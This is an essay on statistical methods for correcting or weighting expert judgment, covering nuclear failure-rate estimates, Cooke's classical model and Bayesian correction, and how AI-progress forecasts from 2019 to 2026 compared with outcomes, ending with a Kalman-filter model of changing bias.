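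The scatter is suspiciously small. Chance variation in the 1972 counts accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and rounding to 1s and 3s would account for about half. The remainder corresponds to a σ of only 0.23 for the analysts' judgment. Experts who have never seen the data don't perform that well, so the analysts may have already consulted the records.

Changing how the estimates are matched to the outcomes has an even larger effect. Each of the lower rows in this table changes one of the five comparisons and keeps the other four the same.

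| Comparison | b | σ |
|---|---|---|
| As in the component table | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Count only the nine diesel failures to start | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Use the study's median for air-operated valves, 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Use the study's median for instruments drifting out of calibration, 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.1 | 1.9 |

None of these changes is absurd, since the 1972 valve count covers every type of valve and many of the instrument reports describe settings that had drifted. The last change alone turns an apparent understatement into a slight overstatement and quadruples σ. Uncertainty about definitions is larger than the statistical uncertainty from having only five components, and would remain if more components with equally loose definitions were added.

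An analyst who has to use a component rate from the Reactor Safety Study should therefore not divide it by 0.56. A b of 1 is easier to defend, since whether the study's rates appear too high or too low depends on how they are matched to outcomes. A σ of 0.47 is too optimistic because the estimates and outcomes share data, while the Zion analysts' reading of the study's ranges implies a σ of 1.3 for a typical component. A σ of about 1 lies between the two and gives an error factor of 5.2, compared with the 3 printed in the study for most pumps and valves.

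## Correcting experts or weighting them

The main alternative to correcting experts is to weight them. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the late 1980s, each expert also answers calibration questions, but the results determine only the expert's weight and leave the expert's estimates unchanged. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) advise against the word "calibration" because engineers take it to mean adjusting the experts, as one would adjust a gauge.

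### Scores and weights

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every calibration question. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert's percentiles are right, true values fall into the intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let sᵢ be the share of the N true values that actually fell into interval i. The mismatch is

r = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

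where an empty interval contributes zero. For an expert whose percentiles are right, r approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that such an expert would have a mismatch of at least r by chance. A score near zero means that the percentiles are hardly compatible with the outcomes.

The information score measures how narrow the expert's distributions are. For each question, the analyst chooses a range slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the true value, usually on a log scale for failure rates. If the expert's interval i has probability pᵢ and covers a fraction gᵢ of that range, the information for that question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/gᵢ). The score is the average over all the questions.

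The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' probability densities. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that maximizes the product of the combined distribution's own calibration and information scores.

Suppose Ellen and Frank answer ten questions about failure rates. On a typical question, the range runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Ellen's percentiles are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and Frank's are 10⁻⁴, 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The last column shows the effect of multiplying all of Frank's percentiles by 3.2.

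| | Ellen | Frank | Frank × 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0003 | 0.83 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.79 |

Ellen's 0.83 is the highest calibration score anyone can get on ten questions. She receives about 1,200 times Frank's weight, and his narrower ranges hardly help him. The method deliberately lets calibration dominate the weights, since calibration scores vary far more than information scores. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

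But Frank's errors have a pattern, because nine of the ten true values were above his median. After correction he deserves 2.6 times Ellen's weight. The classical model discards an expert whom a correction could make the more useful of the two. (The last column flatters Frank, since the analyst chose the factor of 3.2 after seeing the same ten answers.)

An example in Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) shows the same difference. Two imaginary forecasters give chances of rain from 5% to 95% for 1,000 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the rest. Cooke objects to the quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, because it rates the second forecaster higher even though that forecaster's percentages are wrong. An analyst who can recalibrate forecasts should also prefer the second forecaster,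 because the corrected predictions would be perfect.

The calibration score also doesn't measure how far the true value falls outside the range, so a value just above it counts the same as one a thousand times higher. Colson and Cooke defend this because a study may mix bacteria counts with nitrogen concentrations, and errors in such different units can't be added. For positive quantities, however, log errors have no units and can be added.

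### Tests of the weights

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, report results for 45 panels. Performance weights beat both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 of them. In another 15, performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weights came first in one panel and the best expert in two. But these scores come from the same questions used to set the weights, which favors the performance-weighted combination.

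Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the experts' weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. These weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five.

Cooke replied with a different test, splitting the questions in 13 larger studies into halves and using each half to set the weights for the other. Weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. For 20 or more, it is 0.005. The two comparisons within a study also share the same experts, so they are not independent. Weighting did better in both comparisons in nine studies, worse in both in two, and better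 in one of the two in the remaining two studies. If each study is counted once and the ties are left out, the probability is about 0.03, so the evidence was favorable but weaker than Cooke suggested.

Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and one who gives it a 20% chance. After five heads and five tails, the experts have equal weights. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32%. Removing a head instead gives the missing head the same 32% probability.

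The example depends on the even split. After seven heads and three tails, the same procedure gives the removed tosses a typical probability of 52%, slightly better than the 50% from equal weights. Averaged over all possible sequences of ten tosses, the log of this probability equals the log probability the analyst should expect for a new toss after seeing nine. The test is therefore unbiased for scores that add up over questions. The objection may still apply to Clemen's test, because a calibration score isn't a sum over questions.

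Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, averaging over every possible split. The weighted combination scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. Its combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted combination scored higher in 42.

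This is good evidence that weighting improves Cooke's combined score, but the improvement comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. A safety analyst may not want to trade accuracy for narrower ranges, because the calculated risk often depends on the upper tail.

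Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts really differ or some are just lucky. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, repeated this 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Correction depends on this result as much as weighting does, because an expert whose errors didn't persist from one question to the next would have no consistent bias to correct.

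### Objections to correction

An engineer who puts a pump's failure rate at 0.001 can defend that figure to a regulator. If the analyst triples it, the engineer may refuse to defend the result. But an expert given zero weight in the classical model isn't responsible for its result either. Wilson and colleagues point out that the model's combined distribution doesn't represent any real person's views, whereas a Bayesian posterior represents the decision maker's.

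Cooke and Goossens reply that a group doesn't need to believe the result as long as its members agreed on the method beforehand. They doubt that a Bayesian analysis can represent a group, because a group of rational individuals is not a rational individual. This is a problem when rival parties must accept one number. It matters less when one agency is responsible for the risk model. Rival parties could also agree on a correction formula in advance. In either case, the analyst should publish the original estimate beside the corrected one.

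Experts who expect a correction may also offset it in advance. If an engineer divides all her answers by three, including those to the calibration questions, her measured b falls by a factor of three and the correction still works. The correction fails if she divides only her answer to the question that matters to her.

The classical model discourages some of this behavior. Cooke and Goossens explain that, over many questions, experts maximize their expected weight only by stating percentiles they believe. Clemen questioned whether this incentive applies to each question. More importantly, the weights depend only on the calibration questions. An expert with a stake in the pump's failure rate can answer those honestly, earn a high weight and then deliberately skew her estimate for the pump, and neither method would detect it.

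The most serious objection is that a bias estimated from a few questions may be noise. Suppose experts' true values of ln b have mean zero and variance 0.25, and each expert's σ is 1. The table shows the average squared bias that remains if the analyst makes no correction, subtracts the expert's whole average log error, or shrinks that average towards zero with the partial pooling formula given earlier before subtracting it.

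| Calibration questions | No correction | Full correction | Shrunken correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With three questions, fully correcting the experts' estimates is worse than leaving them uncorrected, so the objection holds for naive corrections. Shrinking the correction solves the problem on average if the analyst has a reasonable value for the variance of the experts' biases. An analyst who sets that variance too high will overcorrect again.

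Weights are also sensitive to the choice of questions. Cooke reports that removing one of ten questions often changes the combined distribution's calibration score by a factor of two or three. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the weighting method but not the particular weights in any one study. A shrunken correction changes much more gradually when the analyst adds or removes a question.

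### Errors that weighting leaves in place

Weighting can't remove a bias that every expert shares, but it can help if at least one expert avoids the error. In a panel on how radioactive particles settle from the air, the equally weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.001, and 13 of the 14 true values were above its median. One expert scored 0.52, and the classical model gave that expert all the weight.

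Some panels have no well-calibrated expert. In a panel on the movement of radioactive material through soil, all four experts did badly on 31 questions, and every combination of them had a calibration score of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens blamed the small panel and bad luck. In seven of the 33 newer studies, even the best expert's percentiles failed the usual 5% test. With such a panel, an analyst can at least try to correct the answers by shifting or widening them.

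Averaging densities has an advantage when experts disagree strongly. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging their densities keeps both possibilities, while averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that distributions formed by averaging percentiles failed the 5% test in 18 of 33 studies. The Bayesian formula with a fixed σ has the same weakness as averaging percentiles, so an analyst who corrects experts should use a model that lets disagreement increase σ.

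### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. Wilson and colleagues applied their hierarchical Bayesian model to the 11 calibration questions from the dam erosion study. They grouped the 11 experts into consultants, utility engineers and academics. They then scored each distribution by the average log of its density at the true value, where a higher score is better.

| Distribution | Average log score |
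|---|---|
| Best individual expert | −2.78 |
| Equal weights | −1.70 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | −0.68 |

The Bayesian model typically gave the true value 2.8 times as much probability density as equal weighting did. But it used the 11 answers only for scoring, so it never learned or corrected the experts' biases. Individual experts' ranges usually missed the true value, and the model's ranges were much wider. The improvement therefore comes from how the model pools and widens the experts' distributions.

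Wilson and colleagues also compared the Bayesian model with Cooke's classical model on the 45 Delft panels, leaving out one question at a time when they calculated Cooke's weights. They estimated a probability of 0.66 that the Bayesian model has a higher average log score than the classical model, which is too low to settle which method is better. The corresponding probability against equal weights was 0.999. Cooke's objection to leaving out single questions doesn't undermine the comparison with the classical model, because log scores add up over questions.

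*Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (Hartley and French, 2021) comes closer to testing correction, because its model recalibrates the experts. The model gave medians similar to those from Cooke's weights, but wider ranges. Save's test on 47 studies also found that correction improved the distributions more than the point estimates. The case for correcting ranges is therefore stronger than the case for moving medians, at least when the experts share no large bias.

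Analysts can use both methods, since the Bayesian formula for several experts corrects and weights their estimates. It would give Frank's corrected estimates more weight than Ellen's if his remaining errors were smaller than hers.

### Whether feedback comes soon enough

Meyer and Booker (1990), in *Common problems in the elicitation and analysis of expert opinion*, argue that nobody can fully calibrate experts in risk assessment. Calibration requires immediate, frequent and task-specific feedback, which weather forecasters get but risk analysts rarely do, because the outcomes they care about lie in the future. Meyer and Booker add that people who know they are miscalibrated may overcompensate. They also think correction models are of limited use, because someone has to estimate their terms.

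These requirements matter more for training experts than for correcting them. An engineer needs quick feedback to learn from her mistakes, but an analyst can calculate her log errors from outcomes that took ten years to arrive, and the engineer doesn't need to see those errors. Cooke and Goossens prefer experts who don't learn during the questioning, since their calibration score assumes that each answer is independent of earlier results.

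The other two requirements do apply to correction. Infrequent outcomes give a short track record, and outcomes from a different task add transfer error. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict their scores in their own field. Even questions from the right field can be unsuitable. Clemen and Lichtendahl demonstrated correction with questions about space debris, which Cooke and Goossens consider a poor choice because the experts had no knowledge of individual years.

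Meyer and Booker recommend broad uncertainty ranges instead. This is sensible when an analyst has no relevant outcomes to compare with the experts' estimates, but someone still has to decide how broad the ranges should be. Wider ranges also increase the calculated risk, as they did in the Zion study, even if the experts had overstated it.

Calculated answers can replace some of the missing outcomes. Hathout, Vuillet and colleagues (2019), in *Expert judgments calibration and combination for assessment of river levee failure probability*, asked experts how likely the slopes of imaginary levees were to slide during a flood. They calculated the "true" probabilities by running a stability model many times with randomly varied soil properties. An analyst can create as many calibration questions as needed this way, even for rare failures. But the experts are then scored against the model, so an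 expert who correctly thinks the model underestimates the danger would get less weight under Cooke's method, and a Bayesian correction would pull her estimates down towards the model's mistaken ones.

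## How forecasts about AI compared with what happened

Few risk analysts learn how their estimates turned out, but people who forecast AI progress often find out within a year or two. Since 2019 they have made numerical forecasts of test scores, company revenues and other quantities, and more than a hundred of their questions now have answers. An analyst who wants to correct expert estimates about AI can therefore calculate log errors from actual outcomes. However, these errors differ greatly between groups of forecasters and between the quantities forecast, and hardly any of the answered questions concern harm.

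### Benchmark scores

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

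| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability a forecaster gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions. Both groups expected slower progress than what happened, and the superforecasters were further off.

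An older set of forecasts shows the same error on benchmarks. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers published. These errors cancelled out, leaving no bias across the 69 questions. The forecasters also did much worse than Metaculus forecasters usually do on questions about quantities, despite being offered prize money.

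People who expected rapid progress did better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI published the results. The last column of the table below gives the log error of a forecaster who assumed nothing would change.

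| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Log error | Log error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −0.28 | −0.85 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.19 | −1.09 |
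| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.02 | −0.53 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | −0.64 | −1.87 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.16 | −0.33 |

The respondents' forecasts beat a rule that predicts no change on everything except public concern. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat either this rule or one that extended the current trend. Many of the tournament's questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, where such rules do well. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

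The benchmark errors in the table look smaller than they are because a score can't exceed 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents expected models to leave 12% of the tasks unsolved, and the models left 19%. On Cybench, they expected 38%, and the models left 18%. Measured by unsolved tasks, both forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.6 or more. The outcomes are also a little uncertain, since Epoch AI revised the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis, which nearly doubled the log error for that benchmark.

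Experts' forecasts for 2026 were much too low on one coding benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The record score can't fall, so the log error for 2026 is −0.86 or lower. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 solved five of just 15 problems, so luck may have contributed to the score.

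In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded the forecasts he had made as a panel member, along with other people's. In 2025 he had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected. The best score had reached 94% by September, so his log error was −1.08 or lower.

The panel also forecast 80% time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, and on May 8 METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and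 6 minutes. The experts' log error can therefore be no higher than +0.09, and it will be about −0.6 if the horizon at the end of the year is near the 6 hours that Todd predicted.

### Revenue and public attention

The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey gave them a starting value that was too low. The starting value was $4.7 billion and used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting value. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion and a log error of −0.33, about half the original −0.64. An analyst who treats the full −0.64 as the respondents' bias will overcorrect the next forecast if its starting value is up to date.

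Other forecasters also underestimated revenue. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that it had passed $100 billion by July. The panel's typical forecast was that 4% of work tasks would be done with AI assistance at the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

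Respondents most clearly overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's main problem, more than three times the actual share. Epoch AI suspects that many of them picked a small round number. At percentages this low, answering 2% instead of 1% changes the log error by 0.69, so the size of this error is less meaningful than its direction.

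### Dates and the pace of progress

A forecast of when something will happen can also be scored as the ratio of the predicted waiting time to the actual one. A positive log error then means that progress came sooner than expected. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. He reports that AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

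The researchers expected a wait of more than 29 years. If the solution is correct, the wait was about 1.75 years, so the ratio is about 17 and the log error is +2.8. This is a huge error, but the date of a single discovery is hard to predict even for someone who knows the true rate. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate and the median wait is 29.5 years, about 4% of waits will be shorter than 1.75 years. The solution is therefore about as much evidence against the researchers as any single event to which they had given a 4% chance.

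An earlier survey in the same series put the wait at 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That implies a date around 2050, so the researchers' expected date became later while the models improved.

Similar forecasting questions may resolve differently on the same solution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. The September solution will meet that condition if mathematicians confirm it. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it will stay open at least until a journal publishes a proof. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

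*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described rapid progress towards superintelligence and included many dated predictions. In February 2026, the project's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months.

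The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% is an average across categories such as revenue and benchmarks. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the project didn't want to count so heavily. One forecast has two grades because METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's timelines model but only 0.66 times the pace of its published graph, which contained an error.

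By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and used 75% in their own forecasts. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% may partly reflect the change in questions. Their largest error was again overestimating how much the public would care about AI.

Some of the apparent bias in *AI 2027* comes from treating the scenario's dates as median forecasts. The scenario described the single course of events that its authors found most likely, and their median dates were later. For example, Eli Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the project's model gave December 2028.

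The scenario was also too slow in some respects. It gave the leading company $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion, according to Todd. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on a METR report on Anthropic, that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before, the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They have since moved their forecasts earlier.

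Leaders of AI companies have tended to predict advances too early. Todd suggests that what they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18, which corresponds to a b between 0.33 and 1 for waiting times. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small public tracker, lists one success among five settled predictions. Three of the four misses came from company leaders, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its record probably exaggerates the leaders' bias.

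### Bias by group and quantity

This table compares forecasts from different groups. The last rows show how the same method scores forecasts of climate technology from the 2022 tournament.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | −0.86 or lower |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | at least 94% | −1.08 or lower |
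| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | +0.13 |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | $20bn | −0.11 |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company's revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | $65bn | −0.54 |
| LEAP panelists | Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | −0.35 |
| AI researchers | Years until AI solves a famous problem | 29.5 | 1.75, if the solution is correct | +2.8 |
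| Tournament superforecasters | CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32m tonnes | 0.01m tonnes | +3.5 |
| Tournament domain experts | CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60m tonnes | 0.01m tonnes | +4.1 |

No single b fits these forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, the seven log errors average +0.01, so b is 1.01 and the respondents appear unbiased. If an analyst therefore leaves their forecasts uncorrected, the next revenue forecast may be far too low and the next forecast of public concern far too high. Averaging also hid opposite biases in Prieto's 69 questions.

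The benchmark errors also differ between groups. The tournament's superforecasters expected much less progress than occurred, LEAP's experts gave coding forecasts that were too low by a factor of at least 2.4, and the AI Digest respondents' forecasts had a b of 0.92 across their five benchmarks. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified. Raising every benchmark forecast to correct for experts underestimating AI would have made those two forecasts less accurate.

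Some of the difference comes from timing, since the tournament's participants forecast about three years ahead and the AI Digest respondents only one. Timing doesn't affect the comparison between the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts, who answered the same questions at the same time. The domain experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes. But they also expected more progress in climate technology, which advanced less than expected. They forecast a price of $3.50 per kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50, and the actual price in 2024 was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect more progress in their own fields, which would make them more accurate when a field does well.

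Individuals within a group also differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. A quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's 33%. A b calculated from the panel's median would overcorrect these higher forecasts.

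### One surprise, many wrong answers

Resolved questions about AI are not fully independent tests of a forecaster. One better model can raise scores in mathematics, coding and computer use within a few weeks. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If so, a forecaster who underestimates that ability would be wrong about all five.

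Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued, and this single misjudgment made several of his forecasts too low.

The four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament are much stronger evidence of bias if they were independent. Superforecasters gave them an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less only about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. If all four depended on one surprise, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters were probably biased, but the evidence for that is much weaker than four separate failures would provide.

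More questions from the same year therefore add little to what an analyst knows about b. Suppose that each log error contains a surprise shared by the whole year and a part specific to the question, each with a variance of 0.25, and that surprises in different years are independent.

| Record | Learned b may be off by a factor of (90%) |
|---|---|
| 4 questions from one year | 2.5 |
| 40 questions from one year | 2.3 |
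| 4 questions from four different years | 1.8 |

Most of the detailed forecasts above concern 2025 and 2026, so the analyst's situation is close to the one in the second row. Adding forecasters wouldn't help with a surprise they all share.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament was partly designed to test whether participants' forecasting accuracy could help decide whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently favor either high or low estimates.

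A weak relationship may still exist. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with anything from about −0.15 to 0.15, and luck in the accuracy scores would make a real correlation look weaker. If luck accounted for half of the variance in the scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14. Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, so the scores gave little basis for preferring either group's view of the long run.

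Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about equally accurate.

Even a strong correlation would only show what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100. To correct their estimates, the analyst would need to know the past errors in beliefs of this kind, and no outcomes exist to measure them. Someone who underestimated MATH scores may have underestimated the danger from AI for the same reason. But the danger also depends on safeguards, how people use the models and whether the models behave as intended, and forecasting MATH scores doesn't test a forecaster's judgment about these.

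### Few outcomes about harm

Forecasting tournaments favor questions that a public source will answer on a known date, such as those about benchmark scores or company revenues. Serious harm from AI is rarer, people often dispute its cause, and the companies involved may be the only ones who know the details.

The AI Digest survey came closest with four questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company rates how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium in 2025, 65% that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so the question about it had no answer.

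If the three events were independent and the forecasts calibrated, all three would happen about 12% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every event would score. Epoch AI attributes the error in the weapons forecast mainly to respondents who doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with little training. Many of them had argued that models would not invent new kinds of threat. They were right about that, but a model could get the higher rating without doing so.

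These ratings are the developer's own judgment of what a model could help someone do. They don't record how many people tried to misuse the model or whether safeguards stopped them, so an expert could predict every rating correctly and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the number of attacks.

The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030, and some of them concern actual harm, such as deaths from nuclear weapons or pandemics. But most forecasts of existential catastrophe by that year were very low, and if none occurs, that will favor a forecast of 0.1% over one of 1% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.009 to 1.

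## When an expert's bias changes over time

The algorithm for learning b from known outcomes gives a ten-year-old error the same weight as last month's. That makes sense only if the expert still errs in the same way. An engineer who used to understate failure rates may have learned from her results or switched to a better database.

An expert's bias can also change even if he keeps forecasting in the same way. Suppose a forecaster always predicts that a company's revenue will triple within a year. If revenue doubles, his log error is +0.41. If growth then speeds up and revenue quadruples, his log error is −0.29. An analyst who learned from the slower years that the forecaster overstates revenue will lower a forecast that is already too low.

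### A random walk for log bias

Let μₜ be the log bias, ln b, when the tth outcome arrives, and eₜ the log error of that estimate. The simplest model of a changing bias has two equations:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + wₜ

eₜ = μₜ + εₜ

Between outcomes, the expert's bias changes by a random step with mean zero and variance W. The expert's errors follow the usual error model, with scatter σ². If W is zero, the bias is constant.

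Let m be the analyst's current estimate of the log bias and V its variance. When a new log error e arrives, the analyst updates both as follows:

1. Add the possible drift since the last outcome: R = V + W.
2. Calculate how much to trust the new error: K = R/(R + σ²).
3. Move the estimate part of the way towards it: m becomes m + K(e − m).
4. Reduce the variance: V becomes (1 − K)R.

Engineers call this procedure a Kalman filter. Suppose an expert's m is −0.7, so she typically states about half the true value, and V is 0.05, W is 0.0125 and σ² is 0.25. Then R is 0.0625 and K is 0.2. If her next log error is +0.2, m moves a fifth of the way toward it, to −0.52, and the learned b rises from 0.50 to 0.59. V returns to 0.05 because the outcome reduced the uncertainty by as much as the drift had increased it. If the bias were constant, K would keep shrinking as the record grew, and the hundredth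 outcome would hardly move the estimate.

### Discounting old outcomes

Analysts seldom know W. A simpler rule replaces step 1 with R = V/δ, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) interprets δ as the share of information that survives from one step to the next. If κ is the number of outcomes the record is worth (σ²/V), the update becomes

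κ_new = δκ + 1

m_new = m + (e − m)/κ_new

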